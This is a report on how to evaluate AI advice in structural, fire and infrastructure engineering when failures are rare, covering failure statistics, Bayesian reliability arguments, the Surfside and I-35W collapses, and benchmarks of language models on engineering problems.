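# How to evaluate AI safety advice in structural, fire and infrastructure engineering when failures are rare and delayed

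## What AI advises on in safety engineering, and why the outcome comes late

Structural engineers, fire engineers and the operators of bridges and water networks regularly decide whether something is safe enough to build or to leave as it is. They can draw on building codes, calculations, inspections and their own judgment, and now also on AI. *Implementing AI in structural engineering*, from the Institution of Structural Engineers, lists uses that include finding the right design code, helping to set up computer models of a structure, designing structural elements and assessing the condition of existing structures. In this report, "AI adviser" means any AI system whose output a person uses in a safety decision about a building, a fire design or infrastructure.

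It is hard to tell whether the advice is good. Advice that a floor slab is strong enough may not be tested for forty years, if ever, because most slabs stay up whether or not the advice was sound. Evaluators therefore have to rely mostly on weaker evidence that is available sooner.

### Four kinds of AI adviser

In the simplest case, someone asks a language model about a rule. An architect in Hong Kong might ask how wide an escape stair must be, or which walls must resist fire and for how long. In *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 500 questions on the city's fire safety code, from escape routes to sprinklers and alarms, to test language models.

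Other systems do calculations. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes one that estimates how likely a structural component is to fail when its loads and materials are uncertain. It uses a group of agents, which are language models that can take actions such as writing and running a program. The user describes the component in ordinary words. One agent extracts the quantities, another chooses a method and a third writes the code. A conventional solver, rather than a language model, then computes the probability, but the result depends on the quantities the agents extracted and the method they chose. A last agent explains the result to the user.

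Water utilities use models to rank water mains by how likely they are to break. Raleigh Water's *Machine Learning Projects* describes one such model, among several at the utility in Raleigh, North Carolina. Such a ranking is advice about where to dig first, and it can be useful even if many of the pipes near the top never burst.

The last kind analyses inspection images. In *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on photographs from routine bridge inspections, some of which show dirt, oil stains or insects. The network draws a box around anything that resembles a crack and gives each box a confidence score.

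The rest of this section uses one invented case. An inspector finds a 40-millimetre fatigue crack in a member of a steel road bridge. Cracks of this kind lengthen slightly as heavy vehicles pass. An AI adviser receives the photographs, the drawings and the last inspection report, and advises that the member can stay in service until the next routine inspection, two years away. The engineer in charge accepts the advice and, under the Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models* guidance, remains responsible for the work whatever tool produced it.

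### Why ground truth is scarce

Ground truth is the fact that settles whether advice was right. For the cracked member, it is whether the steel broke within those two years.

Water mains break often enough for a city to check a risk ranking within a few winters. *Using Machine Learning to Assess the Risk of and Prevent Water Main Breaks* (Kumar, Rizvi and colleagues, 2018) reports about 200 breaks a year across 5,263 city blocks in Syracuse, New York, or about one for every 26 blocks. Bridges and apartment towers are designed to fail far less often. Designers often express the target as a reliability index, β, which gives the probability of failure as P = Φ(−β), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The European standard EN 1990 sets a target β of 3.8 over 50 years for the strength of ordinary structures, or about 1 chance in 14,000 of failure. Among a thousand components that exactly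 meet this target, the expected number of failures in 50 years is 0.07, so it would take a very long failure-free record to show statistically that they meet it.

Structures are commonly designed to last fifty years, and many stay in use longer. *BridgeEQA* (2025) reports that nearly 40% of US bridges have reached or passed their design life. If an AI adviser approves a weak detail in a new bridge this year, the consequences might not appear until the 2060s, long after the developer has withdrawn the model.

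Safety margins can also hide bad advice by preventing the failures it would otherwise cause. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a slender steel column that carries an average load of 1,000 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 100 tonnes. Euler's formula for buckling, P = π²EI/L², gives the column's capacity from the stiffness of the steel (E), the shape of the cross-section (I) and the length (L). With average values, the capacity is about 1,830 kilonewtons, which leaves a margin of about 830 kilonewtons. Load and capacity both vary, and the solver calculates about a 1 in 258 chance that the load exceeds the capacity.

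That column's chance of failure, 1 in 258, is more than fifty times the target of 1 in 14,000. Advice to approve it would be badly wrong, but would appear right 257 times out of 258 because the column would stand. If someone had misread a dimension and the real column had 30% less capacity than calculated, or about 1,280 kilonewtons, its chance of failure would rise to about 1 in 10, on the same assumptions about the load. Even then, the column would most likely stand, so nobody would look for the mistake.

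Real structures have stood for about forty years with serious design errors. Champlain Towers South, a twelve-storey apartment block in Surfside, Florida, was built in 1981. Part of it collapsed on June 24, 2021, killing 98 people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) concluded that its safety margins were "too narrow from the start" because the design departed widely from the codes of the day, those codes had limitations of their own, and the builders departed from the drawings. One of the investigation's leaders said that in some places the design provided less than half the strength the code required (Carrier Management, 2026). The Interstate 35W bridge in Minneapolis opened in 1967, and its main span fell in August 2007, killing 13 people. In *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the collapse to a design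 error in the gusset plates, the steel sheets that join the members of a truss. The NTSB had explained in an earlier safety recommendation that the plates at 8 of the 112 joints in the main trusses were roughly half as thick as they needed to be. If an AI adviser had approved either design, no collapse would have exposed its mistake for about forty years.

Even after a structure collapses, investigators can keep disagreeing about how it failed. After five years and two dozen scenarios, NIST named long-term corrosion as the most likely final factor at Champlain Towers South, and dated the first failed connection to about three weeks before the collapse. In *The Champlain Towers South Collapse* (2025), Fadden, Iodice and Klein, who had investigated for insurers and the court-appointed receiver, reported only limited corrosion and considered its significance unclear. They blamed design, construction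 and added load. Allyn Kilsheimer, an engineer hired by the town of Surfside, agreed with NIST about where the collapse began, but in WPTV's *Surfside collapse victims' families react to federal report* he doubted that anyone could date its start to three weeks earlier.

These differences affect how advice is graded. If an AI adviser had looked at the pool deck in 2018, warned about the weight on it and dismissed the corrosion, its priorities would have been right according to one account, but according to the other it would have dismissed what finally brought the deck down.

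### Counting right and wrong advice

An example with invented numbers helps define the terms. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 cracked bridge members like the one above would break if all of them stayed in service for two years. The base rate, the share of comparable structures that fail in a given period, is then 0.2%. An AI adviser sorts the same members as follows.

| | Would break | Would hold | Total |
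|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as dangerous | 18 | 499 | 517 |
| Passed for service | 2 | 9,481 | 9,483 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous members that the adviser flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of safe members that it flags wrongly, here 499 of 9,980, or 5%. Only 18 of the 517 warnings are correct, about one in 29, because safe members far outnumber dangerous ones. Overall accuracy is misleading here. This adviser judges 95% of the members correctly, but an adviser that passed every member would judge 99.8% correctly and miss all 20 dangerous ones.

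Many advisers also give probabilities, which can be tested for calibration, meaning how closely they match the observed frequencies. If the adviser gave each of the 517 flagged members a 3% chance of breaking, we would expect 15 or 16 to break, so 18 is close enough. If it gave each a 30% chance, we would expect about 155 to break, and its probability would be nearly nine times the observed rate.

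Bridge owners never see the "would break" column. Engineers repair the members they believe to be dangerous, so most of those 18 would be repaired before they could fail, and an owner with 500 such members instead of 10,000 should expect only one that would break. Evaluators therefore use a substitute outcome, which they can observe sooner than the failure. If 400 of the 10,000 cracks grow measurably within six months, for example, a tester has 400 events to work with instead of 20. But if 5 of the 20 breaks start from cracks that showed no growth, an adviser could predict growth perfectly and still miss a quarter of the failures.

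### Yardsticks from the code clause to the collapse

An evaluator can compare the advice with several things before the real outcome is known. The table lists them, starting with the one farthest from that outcome. The waiting times are rough estimates.

| Yardstick | What an engineer can learn about the cracked member | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Code clause | Whether the rules let a crack of this length, in this position, remain | Minutes |
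| Calculation | Whether the weakened member meets the reliability target, given assumed loads and steel | Hours or days |
| Expert verdict | Whether experienced bridge engineers with the same photographs and drawings would also leave it | Days or weeks |
| Physical test | Whether a similar cracked member holds in a laboratory, or how far this one strains under lorries of known weight | Weeks or months |
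| Early damage | Whether the crack has grown since the advice | Months or years |
| Failure | Whether the member broke | Years, decades or never |

The top row is the easiest to use. Qiu and colleagues score an answer as fully accurate if it is correct, complete and in line with the Hong Kong fire code. That is a sensible way to test code knowledge, but following the code is not the same as being safe. In Minneapolis, according to the NTSB, generally accepted practice left gusset plates out of the calculations that rated the bridge's strength, and inspectors gave too little attention to signs that the plates were bending. An AI adviser with perfect command of that practice would have left them out too. Codes also contain margins, so a bridge member can fall short of a clause and still carry traffic for decades. An adviser that flags such a member earns full marks on the code without having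 prevented a failure.

Unlike a general rule, a calculation deals with the particular member, but it is only as good as its inputs and formula. Fadden and colleagues calculated that the load on the critical slab connections at Champlain Towers South, at the moment of collapse, was about 85% of their strength by the code's formula, with no safety factors applied, so the deck should have held. They identified three effects that this calculation omitted (sparse reinforcement, decades of sustained load, and bending that reached the columns unevenly) and judged that including them would push the ratio well above 100%. For the cracked bridge member, the weak points would be more ordinary: a plate thickness from an old drawing, a crack that continues beneath the paint, or a guess at the number of overloaded lorries. If the AI adviser and the person checking it both start from the same drawing, their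 agreement confirms little beyond the arithmetic.

Experienced engineers may notice things that no clause or formula covers, such as a blocked drain that keeps the joint wet. They also disagree with one another, and when they agree, it may be out of shared habit. Federal and state officials reviewed the Minneapolis design before construction. According to MPR News' *NTSB investigators surprised by what they found* (2008), the state transportation department reviewed it again in 1977 and 1998, when the bridge gained lanes and a thicker roadway. The thin plates were still there in 2007. If a panel endorses leaving the cracked member in place, it is useful to know that the advice meets the profession's present standard, but the Minneapolis reviewers met that standard too.

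A physical test provides evidence from real steel, but the specimen differs from the bridge. NIST's team built and tested copies of parts of Champlain Towers South and had trouble reproducing the original concrete. A laboratory can load a cracked member until it breaks, but it has to imitate forty years of rust. A load test on the bridge itself shows how the member behaves today, while the advice covers the next two years.

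Early damage is the substitute outcome closest to the real one, because it happens to the actual structure in use. If the crack grows from 40 to 70 millimetres in six months, the advice looks bad, and the engineer can still close a lane. An unchanged crack is weaker evidence that the advice was good, since fatigue cracks tend to grow faster as they lengthen. Some errors also give little sign until late. The NTSB's chairman told MPR News that bridge inspections look for wear and tear and would not have revealed the mistake in the plates' design. Even visible damage helps only if someone recognises what it means. In the weeks before the Surfside collapse, witnesses interviewed by NIST saw a planter wall crack, a gate jam and water run down a garage column, but none of this led to an evacuation.

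A failure reveals less about a single piece of advice than it seems to. Suppose the adviser correctly put a cracked member's chance of breaking at 1 in 1,000. About one in a thousand such members will still break, and its owner will blame the adviser. If the member holds, either the advice was sound or the safety margin absorbed the error, and the engineer can't tell which from the outcome. If the engineer overrules the adviser and bolts a plate across the crack, nobody will learn whether the member would have held without it.

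## What failure-free experience can prove

If one bridge member holds for two years, that is very weak evidence that the advice to leave it in place was sound. The evidence is stronger if many such members hold, and a short calculation shows by how much.

### The rule of three

Suppose an AI adviser has approved n structures. Each has the same unknown probability p of failing within a given period, and the failures are independent, meaning that one makes no other more or less likely. The chance that all n survive is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still plausible after a failure-free record, set this chance to 5% and solve:

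(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of n structures has failed, the 95% upper bound on their probability of failure, p, is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the "rule of three". Three hundred structures without a failure give a bound of 1%. If p were higher than 3/n, a record with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

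With few cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is far from zero even when no failures occur. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which describes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, found no false detections among 20 control components. It reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the false detection rate, calculated with the exact formula, rather than a rate of zero.

The European target for ordinary structures, a reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years, corresponds to a failure probability of p = 0.0000723. Setting 3/n equal to p gives about 41,500 structures, each watched for 50 years without a failure. Watching twice as many for 25 years would not be equivalent, because corrosion and fatigue do much of their damage late.

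Even a good adviser could easily fail this test. If its structures failed at the target rate, we would expect three failures among the 41,500, and the chance of seeing none would be only 5%. If they failed at a tenth of that rate, the chance of at least one failure would be about one in four. After one failure, the evaluator would need about 65,600 structures in total to reach the same bound.

### Why testing alone falls short

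Software engineers faced the same problem when aviation rules began to require less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a failure-free test justifies if the observer starts with no useful beliefs about the program. They assumed a constant failure rate. After a time t₀ without failure, the chance of surviving a further time t is then:

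t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has even odds of running for another 1,000, and it would need a billion failure-free hours of testing to have even odds of running for another billion. The same reasoning applies to a count of cases, so after 1,000 approvals without a failure, the odds are about even that the next 1,000 will also be failure-free.

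Correcting errors as they appear helps less and less over time, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and the ones that remain seldom appear. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to see a failure in a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would come after about 114 years on average.

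Butler and Finelli also considered systems that receive few inputs in use but can process test inputs quickly. If a system handled one input a month, and a tester could run each input in a tenth of a second, the same test would take 16 days. AI advisers are often like this, since an engineer may ask one a few questions a week while a tester can ask thousands in an hour. But, as they point out, the tester also has to determine whether each answer is correct. Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar view when they returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so their main doubt was now whether the test equipment and the method of marking the answers were trustworthy. They added that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit, since what an assessor can show depends on the system and the evidence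 available.

Structural engineers can trust a design method without first watching 41,500 buildings, because they rely on theory and add margins. Margins work because a beam that carries ten tonnes will also carry nine. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini argue that software lacks this continuity, since a program can handle one input correctly and fail on another that is almost identical. An AI adviser that is right about a 40-millimetre crack could be wrong about a 41-millimetre one, or about the same crack described in different words. One alternative Littlewood and Strigini discuss is to avoid needing such high reliability from software. Draft guidance for the UK nuclear industry at the time did not allow designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so any further reliability had to come from other safeguards.

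### What prior evidence buys

An assessor usually knows something about a system before the test starts, and Bayesian inference makes use of this knowledge. The assessor assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, which form a "prior" distribution, then updates it with the test results.

A conclusion drawn from failure-free experience can depend almost entirely on what the observer believed beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer would have to believe before a test to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that a program had a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In their examples, the observer had to start out believing the chance was at least 46%, so the test raised it by no more than four percentage points.

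A prior that seems neutral can also contain strong assumptions. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, started with a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With this prior, 4,602 failure-free demands on the software justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will also succeed. They then kept only the total probability that the prior gives to each of three ranges, and searched for the least favourable distribution that matched those totals. The required number of demands rose to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on the ranges. This roughly tenfold difference came entirely from the smooth shape of the uniform prior, for which the assessor may have had no evidence.

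This approach is called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that he or she can defend, and the mathematics finds the worst case consistent with them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to self-driving cars. Suppose the assessor wants to show that the failure rate is below p, and is already confident, with probability θ, that it is no higher than some stricter goal ε. If no failures occur, the worst case places all of θ exactly at ε and all the remaining doubt just above p, where an unacceptable system is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. For 95% confidence, the required number of failure-free cases is then approximately:

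n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

Under a classical calculation like the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. An assessor already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million fatality-free miles, while one only 10% confident of this would need 476 million.

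The same formula gives these numbers for the structural target, if ε is a hundredth of the target rate:

| Prior confidence that the failure rate is at most a hundredth of the target | Structures watched for 50 years without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 71,800 |
| 50% | 41,100 |
| 90% | 10,400 |
| 95% | 0 |

Good prior evidence can therefore replace most of the failure-free experience that would otherwise be needed, but the assessor must already be 90% confident of a claim a hundred times stricter than the one being assessed. In the last row, prior evidence had convinced the assessor before the first structure was built.

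A single failure can undo the advantage of the 90% prior. Under that prior, a somewhat stricter claim about the cars requires about 190 million miles if nobody dies. Zhao and colleagues calculate that after one death it requires 3.88 billion miles, more than three times as many as under a uniform prior, because the death is strong evidence against the belief that had made the short test sufficient.

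Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assessor could get 90% confidence in a car from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. They note that machine learning rules out most of those methods for the rest of the vehicle. The AI adviser that Jeon and colleagues built is similarly divided. Engineers can check its conventional solver against theory and long experience, but they have no such basis for trusting the language models that supply the solver's inputs.

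A developer's good record does not add much either. Littlewood and Strigini give the probability of another success as (n + 1)/(n + 2) when a development method has succeeded n times out of n and the assessor starts with no other information. After ten successful models, there would still be a one in twelve chance that the next was not good enough. Even that estimate holds only if the new model is comparable to the old ones and somebody has established that all ten were good enough.

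### Comparing two advisers

A firm that is choosing between two advisers may only want to know which is better. If it judges by failures, this takes even more data. Suppose the structures that adviser A approves fail at the target rate, and those that adviser B approves fail twice as often. The firm wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference and accepts a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that B is worse when the two are equal. The number of structures needed for each adviser is approximately:

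n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × (p_A + p_B) / (p_B − p_A)²

If p_A is 0.0000723 and p_B is twice that, n is about 256,000 for each adviser, again over 50 years. We would expect about 19 failures for A and 37 for B in that time.

For rare events, the number of failures needed to detect a twofold difference is about the same whatever the failure rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this kind of calculation to tests in which people try to make a language model produce harmful output. Detecting a fall in the harmful share from 1% to 0.5% takes 3,679 prompts per model, which would yield about 37 harmful outputs from one model and 18 from the other. Detecting a twofold difference in water main breaks takes only about 450 city blocks per adviser over one year, if one block in 26 has a break each year, as in Syracuse.

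The two advisers would also need to advise on similar structures. If A were given the newer bridges, its better record might be due to their age rather than its advice.

### Hidden outcomes, shared causes and replaced models

All these calculations assume that people leave each structure alone, whatever the adviser says about it. If the owner of the 10,000 cracked bridge members strengthens all 517 that the adviser flagged, the only visible failures are the two among the 9,483 that it passed. The owner would see the same record if only two of the 10,000 had been dangerous and the adviser had flagged 517 of the others at random. The record gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1,500 on the failure rate of the members the adviser passed, but it can't show whether the warnings were worth the cost of the strengthening.

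*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses this problem for a monitor that can make a self-driving car brake. A safe outcome after braking does not prove that the car needed to brake. Analysts therefore have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, using data from before the car braked, and the answer depends on their model. A bridge owner could similarly calculate the strength of the original member, or remove it and load it in a laboratory. The paper also shows why records should distinguish missed dangers from false alarms. An assessor who has only the total number of errors can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even while trying to be cautious.

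Shared causes of failure also limit what a failure-free record can prove. Ten thousand buildings that stand for 50 years in a city without a major earthquake provide almost no evidence about the adviser's seismic advice. A major earthquake would test them all on the same day. An AI adviser can add another shared cause, because a model that misreads a clause may repeat the mistake on every project where the clause applies.

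A standard correction, which Kaur applies to AI tests and treats as an approximation, divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each related group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 41,500 structures provide about as much information as 12,200 independent ones. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a conservative Bayesian alternative. Assessors state how confident they are that the outcomes are independent or correlated, and the method finds the worst case.

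Shared causes also reduce the value of a second check. If an AI adviser and an engineer each miss one danger in 100, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested whether failures were independent in 27 separately written versions of the same program. Across a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder for everyone. An engineer and an AI adviser could both overlook the same faint crack in a dirty photograph. In the worst case, they would miss all the same dangers, so both would miss one in 100.

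Finally, developers may replace a model within a year or two. The structures it approved remain in use and keep adding to its record, but by then engineers are using a different model. How much the old record supports the new model depends on how sure the assessor is that the new one is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculated this for a car whose old version had driven 69 million miles without a fatality, just enough to support the claim about human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further miles. With 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and with 80% confidence about 170 million. The last figure is higher than 69 million because the strong prior belief applied only to the old version.

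The same calculation applies when an unchanged system moves to a new city. For an AI adviser, a comparable move might be from steel bridges to concrete car parks.

### What a short test can still establish

Errors in advice are usually much more common than collapses, and a tester who knows the right answers can count them within days. If an adviser answers 300 representative questions without an error, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is 1%. Kaur shows how quickly this evidence weakens as errors become rarer. A model that produces harmful output in 1% of cases would have only about a 0.5% chance of completing 520 prompts without a harmful output, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. A model with a rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance.

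Only dangerous cases count towards n when estimating how often the adviser misses dangers. If 0.2% of members are dangerous, 10,000 routine inspections will include about 20 dangerous members. Even if the adviser catches all 20, it could still be missing up to 14% of dangers. If a tester collects 60 members known to be dangerous and the adviser flags them all, the tester can put the adviser's sensitivity at 95% or more.

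Identifying a bad adviser takes far fewer answers than confirming a good one. An adviser that gets a tenth of its answers wrong has a 95% chance of making at least one mistake in the first 29. Suppose a developer says that its adviser makes fewer than one error in 1,000 answers. Confirming this would take about 3,000 answers without an error, but two errors in the first 50 would be enough to reject it, because an adviser that reliable would make that many in only about one in 800 such tests.

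Testers often repair the errors they find and continue, without deciding in advance when to stop. They then need to know the chance of meeting a new kind of error. A bound meant for a fixed number of cases may not hold if the tester keeps checking it and stops when it looks good enough. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a bound that remains valid however often the tester looks. They tried it on records of AI agents that write software, and needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. When a cheaper but imperfect judge did most of the marking, the method needed only 896 reliably marked sessions, but 8,943 sessions in total. A 10% chance is still high for safety advice, and these agents had failed in 538 different ways.

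These bounds apply to real use only if the test questions resemble the ones engineers ask. Kaur points out that an error-free result on one set of questions puts no limit on the error rate for a different set, unless there is reason to think the two are alike.

Counting an adviser's errors can also help assess the risk of collapse. In the steel column example, a misread dimension raised the chance of failure to about 1 in 10. Suppose all of an adviser's unsafe errors are about that serious, and the limit is 7 failures caused by them per 100,000 structures. The adviser can then make such an error in at most 7 of every 10,000 structures. By the rule of three, confirming this takes about 4,150 answers with no unsafe errors, instead of 41,500 structures followed for 50 years. The result depends on the 1 in 10 figure, which comes from a calculation, and on having 4,150 representative questions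 with reliable answers.

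## Examinations and calculations with known answers

Testers count an adviser's errors using benchmarks, which are large collections of questions. Each benchmark has an answer key that is fixed before the test and taken from a code, a calculation or agreed expert opinion.

### How testers build an answer key

Early tests used examinations written for people. In *Responsible AI in Construction Safety*, Sammour, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave two OpenAI models 385 multiple-choice questions from American safety certification exams. GPT-3.5 answered 73.8% correctly and GPT-4o 84.6%. Both exceeded the certifying board's benchmark, though fire prevention and emergency response were among their weak subjects. The models are long out of date, but the study took two precautions that are still useful. It used private question banks, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training, and it repeated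 the exams five times to check whether the scores were consistent.

Calculation problems can have a more reliable answer key than a question bank, because a second method can check each answer. For *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) collected 200 truss problems, about half of them from textbooks. They solved each problem with exact algebra and again with a numerical method, and kept it only if the solutions agreed and a person had checked the result.

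Marking is easy when the answer is a number or a letter. Apostolakis and colleagues count an answer as correct only if every requested quantity is within 1% of the correct value. If the answer is a computer program, the tester can run it. Explanations and design advice have no single correct wording, so an expert or, increasingly, another language model marks them.

### A key that no engineer checked

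Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, had a language model write both the questions and the key. They divided nine fields, including civil engineering and fire science, into 55 subdomains. For each subdomain, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini wrote 50 questions with answers for every combination of seven kinds of task, such as calculation or troubleshooting, and three levels of difficulty. That makes 57,750 records. Another OpenAI model rated a random tenth of them for quality, but no engineer checked the answers. (AECBench, an earlier benchmark for architecture, engineering and construction, is organised differently. Naser and colleagues describe it as a ladder from memorising to applying, with questions based on codes, tables, calculations and professional documents.)

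Seven models each answered more than 5,000 of the ERI questions. Three smaller models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, each scored the answers from 1 to 5, given the question and the key's answer.

| Model | Mean score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.31 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.96 |

All seven models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 scored 2 or lower on 0.1% of questions, compared with 17.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5's lowest score by field was 4.36, in civil engineering, and every model did worst on design questions.

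These scores mean little if the answer key is often wrong. The strongest models scored 3 or lower on 1.7% of the questions, and Naser and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on the share of the key's answers that contain hallucinations (invented content). They reason that if the key were wrong on a question, the strongest models would still answer correctly, and the judges would mark them down for disagreeing with it.

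That limit depends on how many of the key's errors the check can catch. Suppose a share h of the key's answers are wrong, and the check flags a share c of those. The flagged questions then make up at least h × c of the total, so:

h ≤ 1.7% / c

The 1.7% limit on errors in the answer key holds only if the check catches every error. If it catches half, up to 3.4% of the key could be wrong, and if it catches a fifth, up to 8.5%. Naser and colleagues did not measure what share of errors the check catches.

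It is probably well below 1. Language models learn from many of the same textbooks and web pages, so a strong model may repeat the key's mistake and earn a high score for it. Naser and colleagues reply that the key's author, the tested models and the judges share no training pipeline. This is doubtful because OpenAI made GPT-5 Mini, which wrote the key, GPT-5, which ranked first, and GPT-4.1 Mini, which was one of the judges. Knight and Leveson's experiment found that even separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. A judge can also hide an error by giving more than 3 points to a well-argued answer that contradicts the key.

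A wrong answer in the key raises the score of a model that makes the same mistake and lowers the score of one that answers correctly. Errors in the key can therefore change how models rank, although Naser and colleagues argue that such errors affect all models equally and leave the ranking intact.

A tester could estimate c by planting known errors in the key and counting how many the check flags. Asking engineers to check a random sample, as Naser and colleagues plan to do, would be simpler. If they found no errors in about 175 answers, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1.7% on the error rate, without any assumption about how models agree.

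### When models do the marking

Judges differ in strictness. In the ERI study, Anthropic's model scored answers 0.41 points below the overall average and Mistral's scored them 0.29 above it. The ranking of the tested models was the same under every judge, but a mean of 4.3 would have been noticeably higher or lower with a single judge.

Models grade answers more reliably when a question has one right answer. *EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare answers with the key, and people settled the cases where the two models disagreed. In a manual check of 300 problems, one model had graded 296 correctly and the other 295.

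A marker that is wrong four times in 300 is accurate enough to compare advisers that get a tenth of their answers wrong. It is too inaccurate for the kind of test that needs 4,150 answers without an unsafe error, because it would mismark about 55 of them. The marking instructions also accepted a matching number without its unit in calculation problems, although an engineer who mistook kilonewtons for tonnes would be wrong by a factor of about ten.

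### Repeated runs and changed loads

A language model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. To measure this, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis*, gave simple beam problems to Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model from late 2024. Each problem asked for the forces at the supports of a 10-metre beam, and the model attempted it 500 times. Liu and colleagues call the share of correct attempts "reliability". They then moved the load along the beam one metre at a time and measured reliability again at each position. From these results they calculated "robustness":

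Robustness = 1 / (1 + σ/R̄)

Here R̄ is the average reliability over all positions and σ is its standard deviation.

For a beam supported at both ends and carrying a single point load, average reliability was 87.1%. It fell to 73.1% when a second load was spread over one metre of the beam. Other beams had their second support at mid-span, leaving half the beam overhanging. Reliability dropped sharply when the load moved onto the overhang, in one case to below 10%. An engineer who tried the model once on the easy beam would probably have got a correct answer and seen no sign of these failures.

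The robustness score should be read alongside reliability, because a model that was right 10% of the time at every position would have a σ of zero and a perfect robustness score of 1.

Liu and colleagues then had the same model write a program for OpenSees, a conventional structural solver, instead of working out the forces itself. According to Jeon and colleagues, this approach is now common in engineering. With the solver, reliability rose above 99% on all the original problems, but it depended heavily on the instructions. On three further problems, removing a complete worked example from the instructions cut reliability from nearly 100% to zero.

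In the few remaining errors, the solver calculated the forces correctly, but the model had given it a wrong description of the beam. Sometimes the model had added a support at the beam's free end, or spread a load over two metres instead of one.

### Reworded problems and photographs

*EngiBench* offers broader evidence that setting up a problem is harder for models than calculating. Zhou and colleagues assembled 1,760 problems, 354 of them physical or structural, and tested 16 models of the GPT-4.1 generation, from early 2025 and before. They also wrote three variants of each problem that had a single right answer. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

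| Version of the problem | One-step problems | Multi-step problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9% | 66.6% |
| Different wording or numbers | 81.5% | 61.6% |
| Formulas and constants supplied | 85.5% | 68.6% |
| Pure mathematics | 89.4% | 79.2% |

Zhou and colleagues take the fall in the second row as a sign that models rely partly on surface patterns or remembered problems. But they had the problems rewritten to make the answer as difficult as possible, so some of the fall may come from harder questions. The last row is more informative because the models solved many more of the multi-step problems once someone had turned the description into mathematics, so arithmetic was not their main difficulty.

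Another 43 problems were open-ended tasks from modelling competitions, and Zhou and colleagues scored the answers out of 10. GPT-4.1 did best among the models, with 7.1. The human average was 8.7, but this came from prize-winning entries and top students.

*CivilBench* (Yuan, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) added photographs and tested 17 image-capable models on 972 questions. The strongest models it tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. Each photograph question offers four answers. Yuan and colleagues discarded any that could be answered without the picture, and structural engineers reviewed the rest.

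On average, the models chose the right answer to 80.7% of questions about hazards, causes, repairs and explanations, but to only 48.1% of questions about what the picture directly showed, such as how much damage there was and which component it affected. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the second group, with 60.5%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that general knowledge and cues in the language help with the first group. If so, a model can choose a sensible repair without correctly identifying the damage.

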